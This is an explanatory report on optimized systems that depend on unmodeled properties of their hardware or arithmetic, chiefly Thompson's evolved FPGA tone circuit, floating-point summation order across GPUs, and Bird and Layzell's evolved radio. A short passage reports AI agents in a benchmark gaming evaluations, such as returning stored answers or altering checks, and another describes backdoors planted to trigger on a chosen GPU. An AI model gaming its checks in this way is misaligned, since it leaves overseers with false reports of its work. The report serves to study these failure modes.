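# Trained systems that exploit unmodeled properties of their own hardware or arithmetic

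## What an optimizer sees and what its designers leave out

Some trained systems depend on features of the machine they run on that nobody put into their design. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the best-known case. A search program configured a chip to tell two tones apart, and the circuit it found used interactions between components that were not wired together. In later cases, which involve neural networks and language models, the overlooked feature is more often the computer's arithmetic than its physics.

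In this report, the substrate of a trained system is everything it runs on: the chip and its surroundings, the number format, the compiler and the software libraries. An unmodeled property is a feature of the substrate that the designers' description of the system leaves out.

### Selection by score

Most of the cases involve an optimizer, a procedure that tries out candidate solutions, scores them and moves toward the ones that score well. In evolutionary search, for example, a program holds a population of candidates, each encoded as a string of data, copies them with small random changes, and breeds the next generation from the copies that do best on a "fitness function". *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a walking robot, for which the fitness function might measure how far each controller carries the robot before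 it falls. Because the score depends only on that distance, a controller that exploits an error in a simulation's physics to cover the same distance scores as well as one that walks.

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts one candidate instead of breeding many. A network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The training program measures the network's error on some examples, uses a calculus method called backpropagation to calculate how the error would change if each parameter rose slightly, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. Backpropagation differentiates the formula as the programmer wrote it, which differs slightly from the computation the hardware performs. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) points out that standard differentiation software therefore misses rounding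 effects very close to zero. Evolution strategies instead perturb the parameters at random and estimate the slope from the resulting scores, so the estimate includes any rounding effect that raises the score.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaning robot that gains reward when it brings a mug nearer the sink and loses some when it breaks the mug. The reward can come from a camera or a stopwatch, and the training program needs no formula for how an action produced it. After language models have first learned from text, developers also use the method to teach them skills such as mathematics and coding.

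These methods differ in how much they rely on the designers' description of the hardware. A search inside a simulator can find only what the simulator allows, including its errors, while one that scores candidates on a real device can find anything the device does. Researchers call the second approach intrinsic evolution when each candidate is a circuit that is scored on a physical chip.

### The designer's simplified model

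Engineers can't design an unconstrained circuit on paper because, as Thompson explains, they would need the coupled equations for every piece of metal, oxide and doped silicon in it, at every stage of the work. So they break a system into parts they can understand one at a time, restrict how the parts may affect each other, and repeat the process at a higher level.

The logic gate is a product of this strategy. Designers treat it as a device that takes in 0s and 1s and outputs a 0 or a 1. It is built from a small group of transistors with high gain, so a slight change in input voltage drives the output toward one end of its range. The output is usually at one end or the other, which engineers read as 0 and 1. But the voltage passes through a continuous range in between, and every change takes time. Designers follow rules that keep these intermediate voltages and delays from affecting the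 results, such as using a clock signal to make each part of the chip wait until the others have settled. As long as a circuit follows the rules, the description in 0s and 1s is accurate.

A search on the real chip need not obey the designers' rules. It works with the transistors as they are, including their intermediate voltages and delays, and has no information about which of these effects the designers meant to suppress. Design would be impossible without leaving things out, but as a result the designers' description of the chip holds only for circuits built by their rules.

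### Numbers with a limited supply of digits

Software has a simplified model of the same kind, the real number. A programmer writes a sum as though its terms had unlimited digits, while the machine works in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction that holds its digits. The chipmaker NVIDIA uses −192 as an example in its white paper on the subject. Since −192 = −1 × 2⁷ × 1.5, the sign is negative, the exponent is 7 and the fraction is .5. (The 1 before the point is always there in normal numbers, so the format does not store it.)

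A floating-point format can't represent most real numbers exactly, so the machine rounds each to the nearest number the format can hold. Even 0.01 has no exact binary form. *Floating-point arithmetic*, a survey by Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023), sets out the limits of the three formats that AI work relies on heavily.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Decimal digits, roughly | Smallest normal number | Largest number |
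|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 8 | 23 | 7 | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| float16 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

Float16 and bfloat16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently between range and precision. Experiments at Google suggested that neural network training suffers more from a narrow range than from low precision, so bfloat16 keeps the range of float32 and gives up most of its precision.

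A result above the largest number overflows, usually to a special value for infinity. At the other end of the range, the smallest positive normal float32 number is 2⁻¹²⁶. The next number up is 2⁻¹⁴⁹ larger, but the gap between 2⁻¹²⁶ and zero is about eight million times as wide. IEEE 754, the standard that most hardware has followed since 1985, fills this gap with evenly spaced "subnormal" numbers, which carry fewer digits. Subnormals complicate a circuit and can slow it down, as Boldo and colleagues explain, so some chips and some compiler settings replace them with zero.

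Underflow occurs when a result is too small for the normal format and the machine rounds it, often to zero, which can make a sum badly wrong. OpenAI gives the example of adding 2.5m, −1.6m and m on a machine without subnormals, where m is the smallest normal number. The true total is 1.9m. Adding the first two terms first gives 0.9m, which the machine turns into zero, so the total is m. Adding the last two terms first gives −0.6m, which also becomes zero, so the total is 2.5m.

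The order of additions matters at everyday scales too, though less dramatically. Just above 16,777,216 (2²⁴), float32 can hold only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives a result that rounds back to 16,777,216, so adding 1 twice changes nothing. Adding the two 1s together first gives a total of 16,777,218. So (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) even when the machine rounds every step correctly. NVIDIA's white paper works through a milder case, with three numbers very close to 2, 1 and 8, in which the two orders disagree only in the last bit. Any processor that follows the standard would reproduce both answers, so the disagreement would do no harm if every machine used the same order.

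### Why machines add in different orders

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that runs thousands of threads of computation at once. According to NVIDIA's programming guide, this design lowers the performance of any single thread but greatly increases total throughput. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. It runs in parallel across a set of threads, according to an article in ACM Queue. To add ten thousand numbers, a kernel divides them among the threads, each thread adds its share, and later steps combine the partial sums.

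How the numbers in a sum are divided among threads depends on the chip. In some fast kernels, the threads also add their partial sums to the total in whatever order they finish, so the same GPU can return slightly different totals on successive runs. NVIDIA now offers a summation routine with an option that guarantees the same total on all its GPUs. The option takes 20 to 30 percent longer on large inputs, which helps explain why programmers often don't use it.

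In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) computed the squared Frobenius norm of a 100 × 100 matrix whose entries are all 0.01. This is the sum of the squares of the entries, so the exact answer is 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. They multiplied the matrix's transpose by the matrix and added up the diagonal of the product, which in exact arithmetic has 100 entries of 0.01 and also sums to 1. An NVIDIA A100 gave 0.99999994, and an H100, from the next generation of NVIDIA's data-center chips, gave 0.99999905.

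Neighboring float32 numbers just below 1 are 2⁻²⁴ apart, so the A100's result is one step below the correct answer and the H100's is sixteen steps below. Both chips were working correctly. Their results differ because the software selects a multiplication kernel based on each chip's hardware features, and the two kernels group the additions differently.

An error of one part in a million rarely matters, but it can when a program turns numbers into a choice. An image classifier computes a score for every label and reports the one with the highest, so if two labels are nearly tied, a tiny shift in the scores can change which one it reports. Möller and colleagues therefore write a model's output as f(x; h), a function of the input x and the hardware h, instead of the textbook f(x). On their account, a trained model is a family of very similar functions, one for each kind of machine.

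h has to stand for more than the chip. GPUs usually process inputs in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, may also rearrange the arithmetic. Fortran's rules, for instance, let a compiler replace X − Y + Z with X − (Y − Z). A compiler may also merge a multiplication and the addition after it into one instruction, which rounds once instead of twice. NVIDIA gives an example in which the merged instruction returns 2⁻⁴⁶ and the separate ones return 0, and both answers are correct under the standard.

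Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. This changes the numbers, so a quantized copy is, strictly speaking, a different function from the original.

Even a careful engineer cannot always look up what the hardware will do. Much of modern AI runs on tensor cores, the GPU units that multiply small matrices. *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* quotes the company's 2020 documentation, which does not specify their order of accumulation, rounding or handling of subnormal inputs. Boldo and colleagues found a similar lack of clear documentation across machine-learning hardware as of 2023. They compared it to the years around the floating-point standard's introduction, when programmers had to run special tests to learn how a machine did arithmetic.

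### Four situations that retellings mix

A program called a harness usually runs each candidate solution, checks its output and measures its speed to produce a score. Harnesses have bugs, like any other software, and a search for high scores will favor candidates that score higher because of those bugs.

Reward hacking means scoring well by a route the designers did not intend, without doing the intended task. It can happen because the reward was badly chosen. Dharna and colleagues note that a cleaning robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter might hide things in the wrong cabinets. It can also happen because the environment has a loophole that the developers thought they had closed. *OWE-Bench (2026)*, a benchmark of long engineering tasks for AI agents, counts altering the evaluation machinery, recovering hidden answers, and exploiting gaps between a task and its checks as reward hacking.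 Its auditors recorded an attempt only when the agent's commands showed its purpose. They did not require the agent to state that purpose, because models differ greatly in how much of their reasoning is visible.

Stories about surprising machines often run reward hacking together with quite different things. It helps to keep four situations apart.

One case is a solution that depends on an unmodeled physical or numerical effect, as the evolved tone circuit did. The circuit told the tones apart as intended, so it was not reward hacking in the sense just given. The concern is that its score may not hold on a different chip or in conditions other than those in which the search measured it.

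A solution that exploits a flaw in the measuring program, by contrast, does not do the task on any computer. In one example from *OWE-Bench*, an agent returns stored public answers by part name instead of doing the engineering. Fixing the measuring program removes the agent's score. Lehman and colleagues group software and hardware bugs under one heading, "unintended debugging", which suits a collection of surprises but obscures a practical difference. A flawed measuring program needs to be repaired, while a solution that depends on one chip needs to be tested on others.

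People build in some of these dependences on purpose. Möller and colleagues, for example, planted errors in image classifiers that appear only when the model runs on a chosen GPU. An optimizer may do much of the work in such cases, but a person chose the goal, so the result is good evidence that a model can behave this way and weak evidence that ordinary training would ever make it do so.

The last case is variation between machines that nobody optimized for. The A100 and the H100 compute different norms for the same matrix, and no search selected for this difference or exploited it. But a system can come to depend on numerical differences like this one, either because an optimizer finds them by chance or because a person builds the dependence in deliberately.

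The four situations can overlap. A GPU program might compute with fewer digits than its task called for and pass because the harness tolerates small errors. It would then rely on both a real property of the arithmetic and a loose check. An experiment that changes one thing at a time usually settles such a case, for example by moving the program to another chip under the same harness or tightening the harness on the same chip. Not every published case includes such an experiment, so the following sections place each case among the four situations as far as its evidence allows.

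## A circuit evolved on a chip to tell two tones apart

Adrian Thompson ran the tone experiment at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s to see what an evolutionary search would find on a real chip if it didn't have to follow a digital designer's rules. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands had already argued for dropping those rules in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (1996), which came from the same laboratory. But they considered simulation problematic for this kind of work, and they worried about robustness to noise and hardware faults. Both problems later arose with the tone circuit.

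### A hundred cells and no clock

The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). An FPGA is a grid of logic cells whose functions and wiring depend on bits in a memory, so a computer can turn it into a new circuit by writing new bits. The XC6216 has 64 × 64 cells, and Thompson limited the search to a 10 × 10 corner. Each cell could compute any logical function of two inputs, or use one input to choose between two others. It exchanged signals only with its four neighbors, and could pass a neighbor's signal straight through. Each cell took 18 bits to configure, so a string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit, and there were about 10⁵⁴² possible strings. The search could load any of them without damaging the chip, because the chip's internal connections all run one way and no string can join two outputs.

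The input was a square wave, a voltage that jumps between low and high, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. The output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to time the input, but Thompson allowed neither. A cell passes a signal on in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long. The hundred cells had to measure these intervals using only the connections among themselves, and many people told Thompson that it could not work.

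### How the search scored a circuit

A desktop PC held a population of 50 strings, all random at the start. To score one, the PC reset the chip, loaded the string and played ten half-second bursts of sound into the input, five of each tone in a random order. An integrator, a small analog circuit that adds up a voltage over time, measured the output during each burst. If iₜ is the integrator's reading for burst t, S₁ the set of 1 kHz bursts and S₁₀ the set of 10 kHz bursts, then

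fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ Σ iₜ (over t in S₁) − k₂ Σ iₜ (over t in S₁₀) |

with k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973. The score is high when the average output voltage differs a lot between the tones. Because of the absolute value, it makes no difference which tone produces the higher voltage.

The two unusual constants differ by less than one percent, but the experiment needed them. The integrator used to measure the output responded slightly differently to the two square waves. With both constants set to 1, a circuit that merely copied its input to its output scored slightly above zero. The search first exploited this difference in the measuring equipment and got stuck on such circuits. Thompson chose the constants by experiment so that copying would score zero.

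An earlier version of the score had failed because it checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 0 from a logical 1, so small improvements didn't raise it. With the integrator, any widening of the gap between the two average voltages raised the score.

Each new generation kept the best circuit unchanged. The search bred the other 49 from parents it chose by rank, with the best circuit expected to leave twice as many offspring as the middle one. It spliced two parents together 70 percent of the time and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each string. Scoring each circuit took about five seconds, so 5,000 generations of 50 circuits required roughly 250,000 trials and two weeks of playing tones. The whole run took two to three weeks, and Thompson worked on another project in the meantime.

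### From copying the input to a clean answer

An oscilloscope on the output pin recorded the best circuit's output as evolution progressed. In the random starting population, the best circuit produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input, and its score was due to noise. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied the input, with an added ripple too fast for the chip's cells to have produced by switching properly between 0 and 1. By generation 650, the output stayed high for the 1 kHz tone, apart from occasional dips, but still copied the 10 kHz tone. By generation 1,100, this partial solution was nearly perfect.

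By generation 1,400, the changes that raised the circuit's score for the pair of tones had also removed its tidy response to one of them. The output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with ragged waveforms for both. Thompson wrote that the waveforms of generation 2,550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". At that stage the output was not yet a clean 0 or 1, and the search was using the intermediate voltages that designers suppress.

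By generation 2,800 the circuit's output had reversed to low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, which the scoring allowed. The only remaining errors were some rapid glitches during the 10 kHz tone. The output looks perfect in the oscilloscope photograph from generation 3,500, though rare spikes persisted until about generation 4,100. It did not visibly change over roughly the next thousand generations, and Thompson chose the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. When the tone changed, that circuit's output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts with no visible delay.

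### Which cells mattered

Thompson then worked out which of the hundred cells the circuit needed. He first traced every route through wires and cells that led to the output. He assumed that a cell might respond to any of its inputs, even one that its logical function should ignore, because nobody knew how these cells behave in fast feedback loops. About half of the cells had no route to the output, so he left them out of the diagram.

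The second step tested the cells on the running chip. A program picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, and scored the circuit again. If the score fell, the program removed the clamp. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another cell, gradually building the largest set it could clamp without lowering the score. These trials were longer than those used during evolution, to reveal smaller losses. Even then, some cells in the top-left corner each had an effect too small to register, but clamping all of them together noticeably worsened performance. Thompson settled those cases partly by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time for stray spikes.

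Thirty-two cells remained, including some that the first step had removed. Those cells, shaded gray in Thompson's diagram, had no connected route to the output, yet clamping them made the circuit worse. Clamping a gray cell in the top-left corner had a slight effect, either some unwanted pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Clamping one at the bottom right had a severe effect. Two working signals passed through that cell, but the result of its own logical function was not used. Thompson concluded that the gray cells must influence their immediate neighbors by some means other than the normal wiring. He suggested the shared power-supply lines or electromagnetic coupling as possibilities, but tested neither.

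Retellings often get these numbers wrong. A popular version has 37 logic gates, five of them unconnected. Thompson counts 32 cells in total, including the gray ones, and does not state in the text how many are gray. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) describes the circuit as using 100 of 24,000 available gates, but 100 is the number of cells the search was allowed to use, out of 4,096 on the chip.

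### How the circuit kept time

Thompson later worked with Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex, to find out how the circuit measured time. Because the inside of an FPGA is hard to inspect, they combined indirect methods. They varied the input, monitored power consumption, and routed internal signals to an outside pin one at a time, though this rerouting sometimes stopped the circuit from working. In *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, Layzell (1998) complained that test equipment can reach only a small region of an FPGA, and presented a separate test board for such research. A later search for an oscillator on that board produced a radio receiver instead.

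The circuit's output changes only when the input falls from high to low. It depends on how long the input has just been high, which is 500 microseconds for the 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds for the 10 kHz tone. The circuit gives the right answer even for a single isolated pulse, although the scoring did not require this. The answer appears within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse.

The circuit puzzled the researchers because it appears to do nothing during an input pulse. An OR gate with a 1 on one input outputs 1 regardless of its other input, and the circuit contains a cascade of gates with this kind of override. When the input goes high, the cascade breaks the feedback loops in two of the circuit's three parts and forces every gate there to a fixed value within 20 nanoseconds. The third part, which holds the output, also stays constant. Power consumption falls to its resting level.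 The researchers built a detector on the chip for pulses too brief to show up at a pin, and it detected none. Yet 200 nanoseconds after the input pulse ends, the output depends on how long that pulse lasted.

Something other than ordinary circuit activity must therefore record the duration. Thompson and his colleague simulated the circuit with many different delays and stray capacitances, but the simulated circuit never told the tones apart. They also rebuilt it from separate small chips, imitating the way the FPGA makes its gates, and that version failed too. The memory of the pulse seems to depend on some property of the FPGA itself. They guessed that a stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, but could not confirm it. They ruled out hidden signals, self-heating and metastability, in which a component hovers between 0 and 1.

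The researchers used the evolutionary record to help explain the rest of the circuit. The first ancestor to respond to the tones produced a steady low output during a pulse, then oscillated at one of two frequencies depending on the pulse's length. In the final circuit, one part still starts oscillating in one of two ways, and the other two parts use the difference between these oscillations in the first 100 nanoseconds to produce a steady output. The researchers reproduced this later stage in simulation. They found that it relies on precise delays in the signals between the parts, and that the gray cells all lie on or next to the paths of those signals. Changing the delays in the simulation caused errors like those from clamping the gray cells.

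This showed that the gray cells adjust some sensitive delays, but not whether their influence travels through the power lines or through electromagnetic fields. The memory at the core of the timing mechanism also remained unexplained. Both the gray cells' influence and this memory are unmodeled properties of the substrate, but the circuit could not do the task without the memory, while the gray cells only refine its performance.

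A circuit with feedback can run normally for a long time and then change its behavior, and a five-second test would almost never catch this. The researchers did not fully understand how this circuit worked, but their analysis showed that each high half-cycle of the input forces the whole circuit back to the same stable logical state. They therefore judged such long-term failures very unlikely.

### Moving it to other temperatures and other silicon

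During evolution, the temperature of the chip's case stayed within about 5°C of 31.2°C. At 31.2°C, the final circuit separated the 1 kHz and 10 kHz tones by a comfortable margin, giving a steady 0 volts for any frequency below 1.6 kHz, a steady 5 volts for any above 4.5 kHz, and a mixture of the two in between. Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0°C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. At both temperatures the output was wrong for a small fraction of the time, dropping to 0 volts for the 10 kHz tone when the chip was hot and jumping to 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone when it was cold.

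The circuit worked perfectly across the 10°C range that occurred during the search, and made occasional errors outside it. Thompson was not surprised, because the circuit's only time reference was the behavior of its components, which changes with temperature. By contrast, a conventional digital circuit usually behaves the same at every temperature until it nears its limit, then fails abruptly.

To test how much the circuit depended on one patch of silicon, Thompson loaded the whole final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The previous best circuit lost about 7 percent of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, about seven hours of scoring at the original pace, the population again contained a perfect circuit. When Thompson moved this population back to the original region, the leading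 circuit again lost some of its score, while another worked perfectly.

Thompson did not test the circuit on a second chip in this paper, though many retellings say he did and that it failed. He argued that the circuit would surely stop working on another chip because every chip has slightly different delays and capacitances, and he used the second region to investigate. The later analysis did test the circuit on another, nominally identical FPGA and reported that performance got worse, without saying by how much.

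The retellings are therefore right that the circuit depended on its particular chip, but they exaggerate its fragility. The measured dependence was fairly mild, and the variety left in the population made the circuit easy to repair. This is less helpful to a manufacturer who wants to load one configuration onto thousands of chips, because rerunning even a short search for each chip would be expensive.

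*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, describes the same problem in circuits evolved on FPGAs to switch their output at a chosen frequency. Their actual frequencies varied with temperature and with the piece of silicon they ran on. They also met the scoring criterion through aliasing, in which an instrument that samples too slowly records a fast oscillation as a slow one.

### Scoring on several chips at once

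As a remedy, Thompson proposed testing candidate circuits under more varied conditions. He planned to use about ten chips of the same model from separate production batches, hold them at different temperatures with electric heat pumps, and vary their supply voltages. Each candidate would run on all the chips at once, so scoring would take no longer than before, and a circuit that relied on one chip's peculiarities would score badly. (Roboticists add noise to simulators for a similar reason.) Thompson thought the plan had a good chance of working but did not promise that it would, since no set of tests can cover every combination of conditions.

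Thompson (1998) named the resulting apparatus the "Evolvatron" in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*. Whitley and colleagues describe it as a controlled environment that exposes candidate circuits to a range of conditions while they evolve.

Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, then used several chips to evolve a tone discriminator that worked on all of them. Silva and Floriano (2009), in *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos*, a student report from the University of São Paulo, go through the experiment in detail. It used four XC6216 chips with different manufacturing origins, temperatures and power supplies, and placed the circuit in a different region of each. Every chip c received a score E꜀ much like the one from 1997, based on the difference between the average outputs for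 the two tones, with a penalty for stray switching. The circuit's fitness was the worst of the four scores:

fitness = min(E₁, E₂, E₃, E₄)

Each circuit was scored by its minimum across the four chips, so it could improve its score only by doing better on the chip where it performed worst. An average would have let better results on three chips make up for a failure on the fourth. The search was simpler than in 1997, with a population of one circuit and three random changes to make each new candidate.

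The final circuit worked on all four chips. It ran for 24 hours without an unwanted transition, and cooling to −50°C did not affect it. Its one shortcoming was that the output took several cycles to respond when the tone changed.

A standard circuit simulator also reproduced the new circuit's behavior from an ordinary digital description of the cells and their delays. It needed no fine adjustment, though it ran more than 60,000 times slower than the real chip. The simulator had never reproduced the 1997 circuit's behavior. The new circuit is built around an oscillator made of three cells. For one tone, the oscillator reverses an odd number of times and ends in the opposite state, while for the other it ends in the state where it began. Most of the remaining cells delay the signal that feeds back into the oscillator. A digital designer might not have thought of this mechanism, but the usual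 digital model describes it fully.

The four chips may not account for all of this, because the second experiment also supplied every chip with a 6 MHz clock signal from an external crystal. The search did not have to use the clock or produce a conventional clocked design, but the final circuit does seem to have used it, since the simulator reported timing faults in a clocked component of one cell. A crystal keeps nearly the same time whatever chip it is attached to, so it could have provided the time reference that the 1997 circuit had to get from the silicon. A run with four chips and no clock would show how much the varied testing contributed by itself. Silva and Floriano do not describe such a run, or a trial on a fifth chip that had played no part in the scoring.

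### Repeats on modern chips

Work of this kind nearly stopped when Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series. Researchers had depended on these chips because Xilinx published what each configuration bit did, and manufacturers later kept that information secret. The work could resume after programmers reverse-engineered the configuration format of another FPGA, the Lattice iCE40, and presented the result at a hackers' congress in Hamburg in 2015.

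Whitley and colleagues used the iCE40 to check whether modern chips of the same model still differ enough to matter. They first built an oscillator by hand, without evolution, by linking the 96 logic blocks in the chip's middle column into a chain. They loaded the same configuration bits onto four chips, which ran at 9.365, 9.503, 9.538 and 9.912 MHz at room temperature, a spread of nearly 6 percent. A clock would hide such differences, but they can affect a circuit that keeps time by its own delays.

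They then evolved an oscillator with a fitness of 1/|f − n|, where f is the target frequency and n the number of pulses counted in one second. This score ignored the spacing of the pulses. The search reached the maximum score within 100 generations, but the output was a high voltage with dips at irregular intervals rather than a regular oscillation. The counter registered a pulse whenever the voltage recovered. Over repeated measurements, the frequency differed from the target by as much as 100 Hz.

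On two of three other chips, this circuit gave no measurable output, and on the third it ran at about 30 kHz, far from its normal frequency. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude, until the output fell to 0 volts. The circuit recovered when the chip cooled. After being refrigerated to 7°C, the chip produced no proper output until it had warmed up for several minutes.

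These failures are much more severe than anything Thompson measured, though they come from one circuit on three other chips. That circuit was already unstable on the chip where it evolved, and it had evolved for only about 100 generations instead of 5,000. The result is better evidence that a short search can produce a very fragile circuit than that modern chips make every evolved circuit fragile. The group has since released its software as *BitstreamEvolution*, which can search for circuits based on pulse counts or signal variation. It can also run without an FPGA to check that the software works, but only one of its three modes scores circuits on real hardware.

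In 2021 Whitley and colleagues were still trying to repeat the tone experiment itself, and the electronics magazine Elektor challenged readers of its *Circuit Shorts* column to do the same. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes mapping the old Xilinx design onto an iCE40 and evolving a working tone discriminator there, so the original result did not depend on a peculiarity of the discontinued Xilinx chip.

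Their method also reconfigures the chip more than 130 times as fast as previous approaches. For comparison, Whitley and colleagues needed about 3.5 seconds to load each candidate. Thompson's paper follows a single successful run, which cannot show how often such a search comes to rely on effects outside the designer's model. Faster loading makes it more practical to repeat the search many times to find out.

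## Evolved circuits that used the laboratory around them

Thompson's tone circuit depended on the silicon it evolved on. A few years later, other researchers at Sussex evolved circuits that depended on things outside the circuit, including radio waves from nearby computers. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) describes these circuits and argues that no simulation could have produced the strangest of them.

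### Ten transistors and no capacitor

The circuits evolved on Layzell's "evolvable motherboard", a test board with a triangular grid of about 1,500 electronic switches and sockets for whatever components a researcher wants to try. The switches can join the components in any combination, and a PC can load a new circuit in less than a millisecond. A closed switch acts as a small resistor with a little capacitance and inductance, so the switches can become working parts of a circuit. In an early trial, Layzell gave the search a poor NOT gate, a circuit that should output 1 for 0 and 0 for 1. The search tripled the gate's score, mainly by putting several switches side by side to lower the resistance of one connection.

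In the main experiment, Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steadily repeating signal. Engineers usually set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Low frequencies need large capacitors, which are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell gave the search ten bipolar transistors, no capacitors and a target of 25 kHz.

A loop of logic gates will usually oscillate, but a network of transistors does so only when its voltages and currents are set precisely. Random circuits almost never meet that condition. Layzell confirmed this in preliminary runs that rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation. To get the search started, he decided to reward any output signal for its amplitude, even if it was only noise. The score was

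fitness = a + k × (fₘᵢₙ / fₘₐₓ) × (T − |T − f|) if f is above 60 Hz, and

fitness = a otherwise,

where a is the average amplitude of the output, f its average frequency, fₘᵢₙ and fₘₐₓ the lowest and highest frequencies recorded, T the target and k a constant. The last factor is largest when f equals T. The ratio fₘᵢₙ / fₘₐₓ is 1 for a perfectly steady signal and falls as the frequency wanders. The 60 Hz limit kept the search from earning frequency points with hum from the British mains supply, which alternates at 50 Hz.

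The PC waited 5 milliseconds for the measuring equipment to settle, then took 20 readings 100 microseconds apart, so it observed each circuit for 2 milliseconds. A converter turned the output's frequency into a voltage before the PC sampled it, which prevented the aliasing that spoiled the Bell Labs oscillators.

Ten of the 20 runs produced a real oscillator, within 1 percent of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell call these the first intrinsically evolved oscillators to reach their target frequencies.

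Bird and Layzell could not work out how the oscillators kept time. Probing a typical one ruled out beat frequencies, in which two fast oscillations combine to make a slow one. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30 percent, but manufacturers define "identical" loosely. Layzell notes that the gain of one common transistor varies from 200 to 800, while most simulations assume 350. The circuits did not oscillate in simulation, even with all the stray capacitance that Bird and Layzell expected the real ones to contain. They suspected that the switches were important, but they could probe only the connections to a switch, not the circuitry inside it.

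### A radio receiver that scored as an oscillator

Some other circuits earned high scores, but an oscilloscope showed that they were not oscillating stably. Their signals had amplitudes of only 10 to 50 millivolts, and the frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory.

A receiver of this kind needs an aerial and an input with very high impedance, so that it doesn't drain away the faint signal. The copper tracks of the circuit board served as the aerial. They led to an open switch, which had an impedance of at least 100 million ohms and let a trace of the signal through, though a designer would treat it as a gap in the circuit. Many of the circuits that failed to oscillate also reacted to people. The steady part of the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close and stayed high while the hand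 was there. It fell if the person was earthed.

Two features of the scoring allowed the radios to score well. First, the score included amplitude, so a circuit could earn points by amplifying stray signals before it produced any oscillation of its own, and it earned more by amplifying them more. Second, the test window lasted only 2 milliseconds. A 25 kHz signal completes 50 cycles in that time, which is enough to measure its frequency but too few to show that the frequency will soon drift. A longer test would probably have exposed the radios. Removing the reward for amplitude would have been harder, because Layzell had added it to get the search started.

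The radio is therefore a mixed case, because it relied on a real but unmodeled property of the substrate and also passed an overly loose test without doing the task. The evidence that PCs were the source is good but indirect. The circuits' reaction to a hand confirms that they had a very high input impedance, but it does not identify the signal. Bird and Layzell do not report switching off the PCs or shielding the board, and they write only that "it seems" the circuits had amplified radio signals.

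Popular accounts simplify the paper's results. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes a single circuit with a steady output and frequency, which passed a computer's hum into an oscilloscope. The paper describes several circuits with unsteady outputs, which were scored using readings from the frequency converter, not the oscilloscope. In New Scientist's *Radio emerges from the electronic soup* (2002), Graham-Rowe wrote that the circuit "had cheated" and did not mention that half the runs had produced working oscillators.

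According to Graham-Rowe, the search ran for several thousand generations, and Bird guessed that one key mutation had let the circuit pick up radio frequencies. The search program scored every candidate on the real board with the PCs' signals present, so it could reward such a mutation as soon as it occurred. A finished system without such feedback would have a much harder time finding a radio link, which limits what the case implies for confining software. The evolved circuits also only received signals, and the experiment did not require them to send any or to extract a message from one.

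### An oscilloscope, a soldering iron and the order of the switches

In an earlier experiment, an oscilloscope became part of the circuit it was measuring. Layzell was again using the search to find a NOT gate, this time starting from random circuits, and after about 2,500 generations it found one that behaved almost perfectly. But the circuit didn't use the board's 0-volt line, and it should not have worked without it. Its only path to 0 volts ran through the oscilloscope, which has an input resistance of 10 million ohms. When Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope, the circuit stopped working.

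This gate scored almost the same with other sets of transistors, so it did not depend on particular ones. Bird and Layzell report that it also worked in a standard circuit simulator with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope. It is the best explained of these cases because the researchers could both remove the dependence on the oscilloscope and reproduce it. A later NOT gate, evolved with ten transistors available, did not need the oscilloscope.

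Some of the evolved oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. The laboratory had high-quality power supplies and extensive filtering, but the circuits were apparently sensitive to tiny disturbances in their supply voltage. A stopped circuit worked again once the PC reloaded it, whether the iron was on or off.

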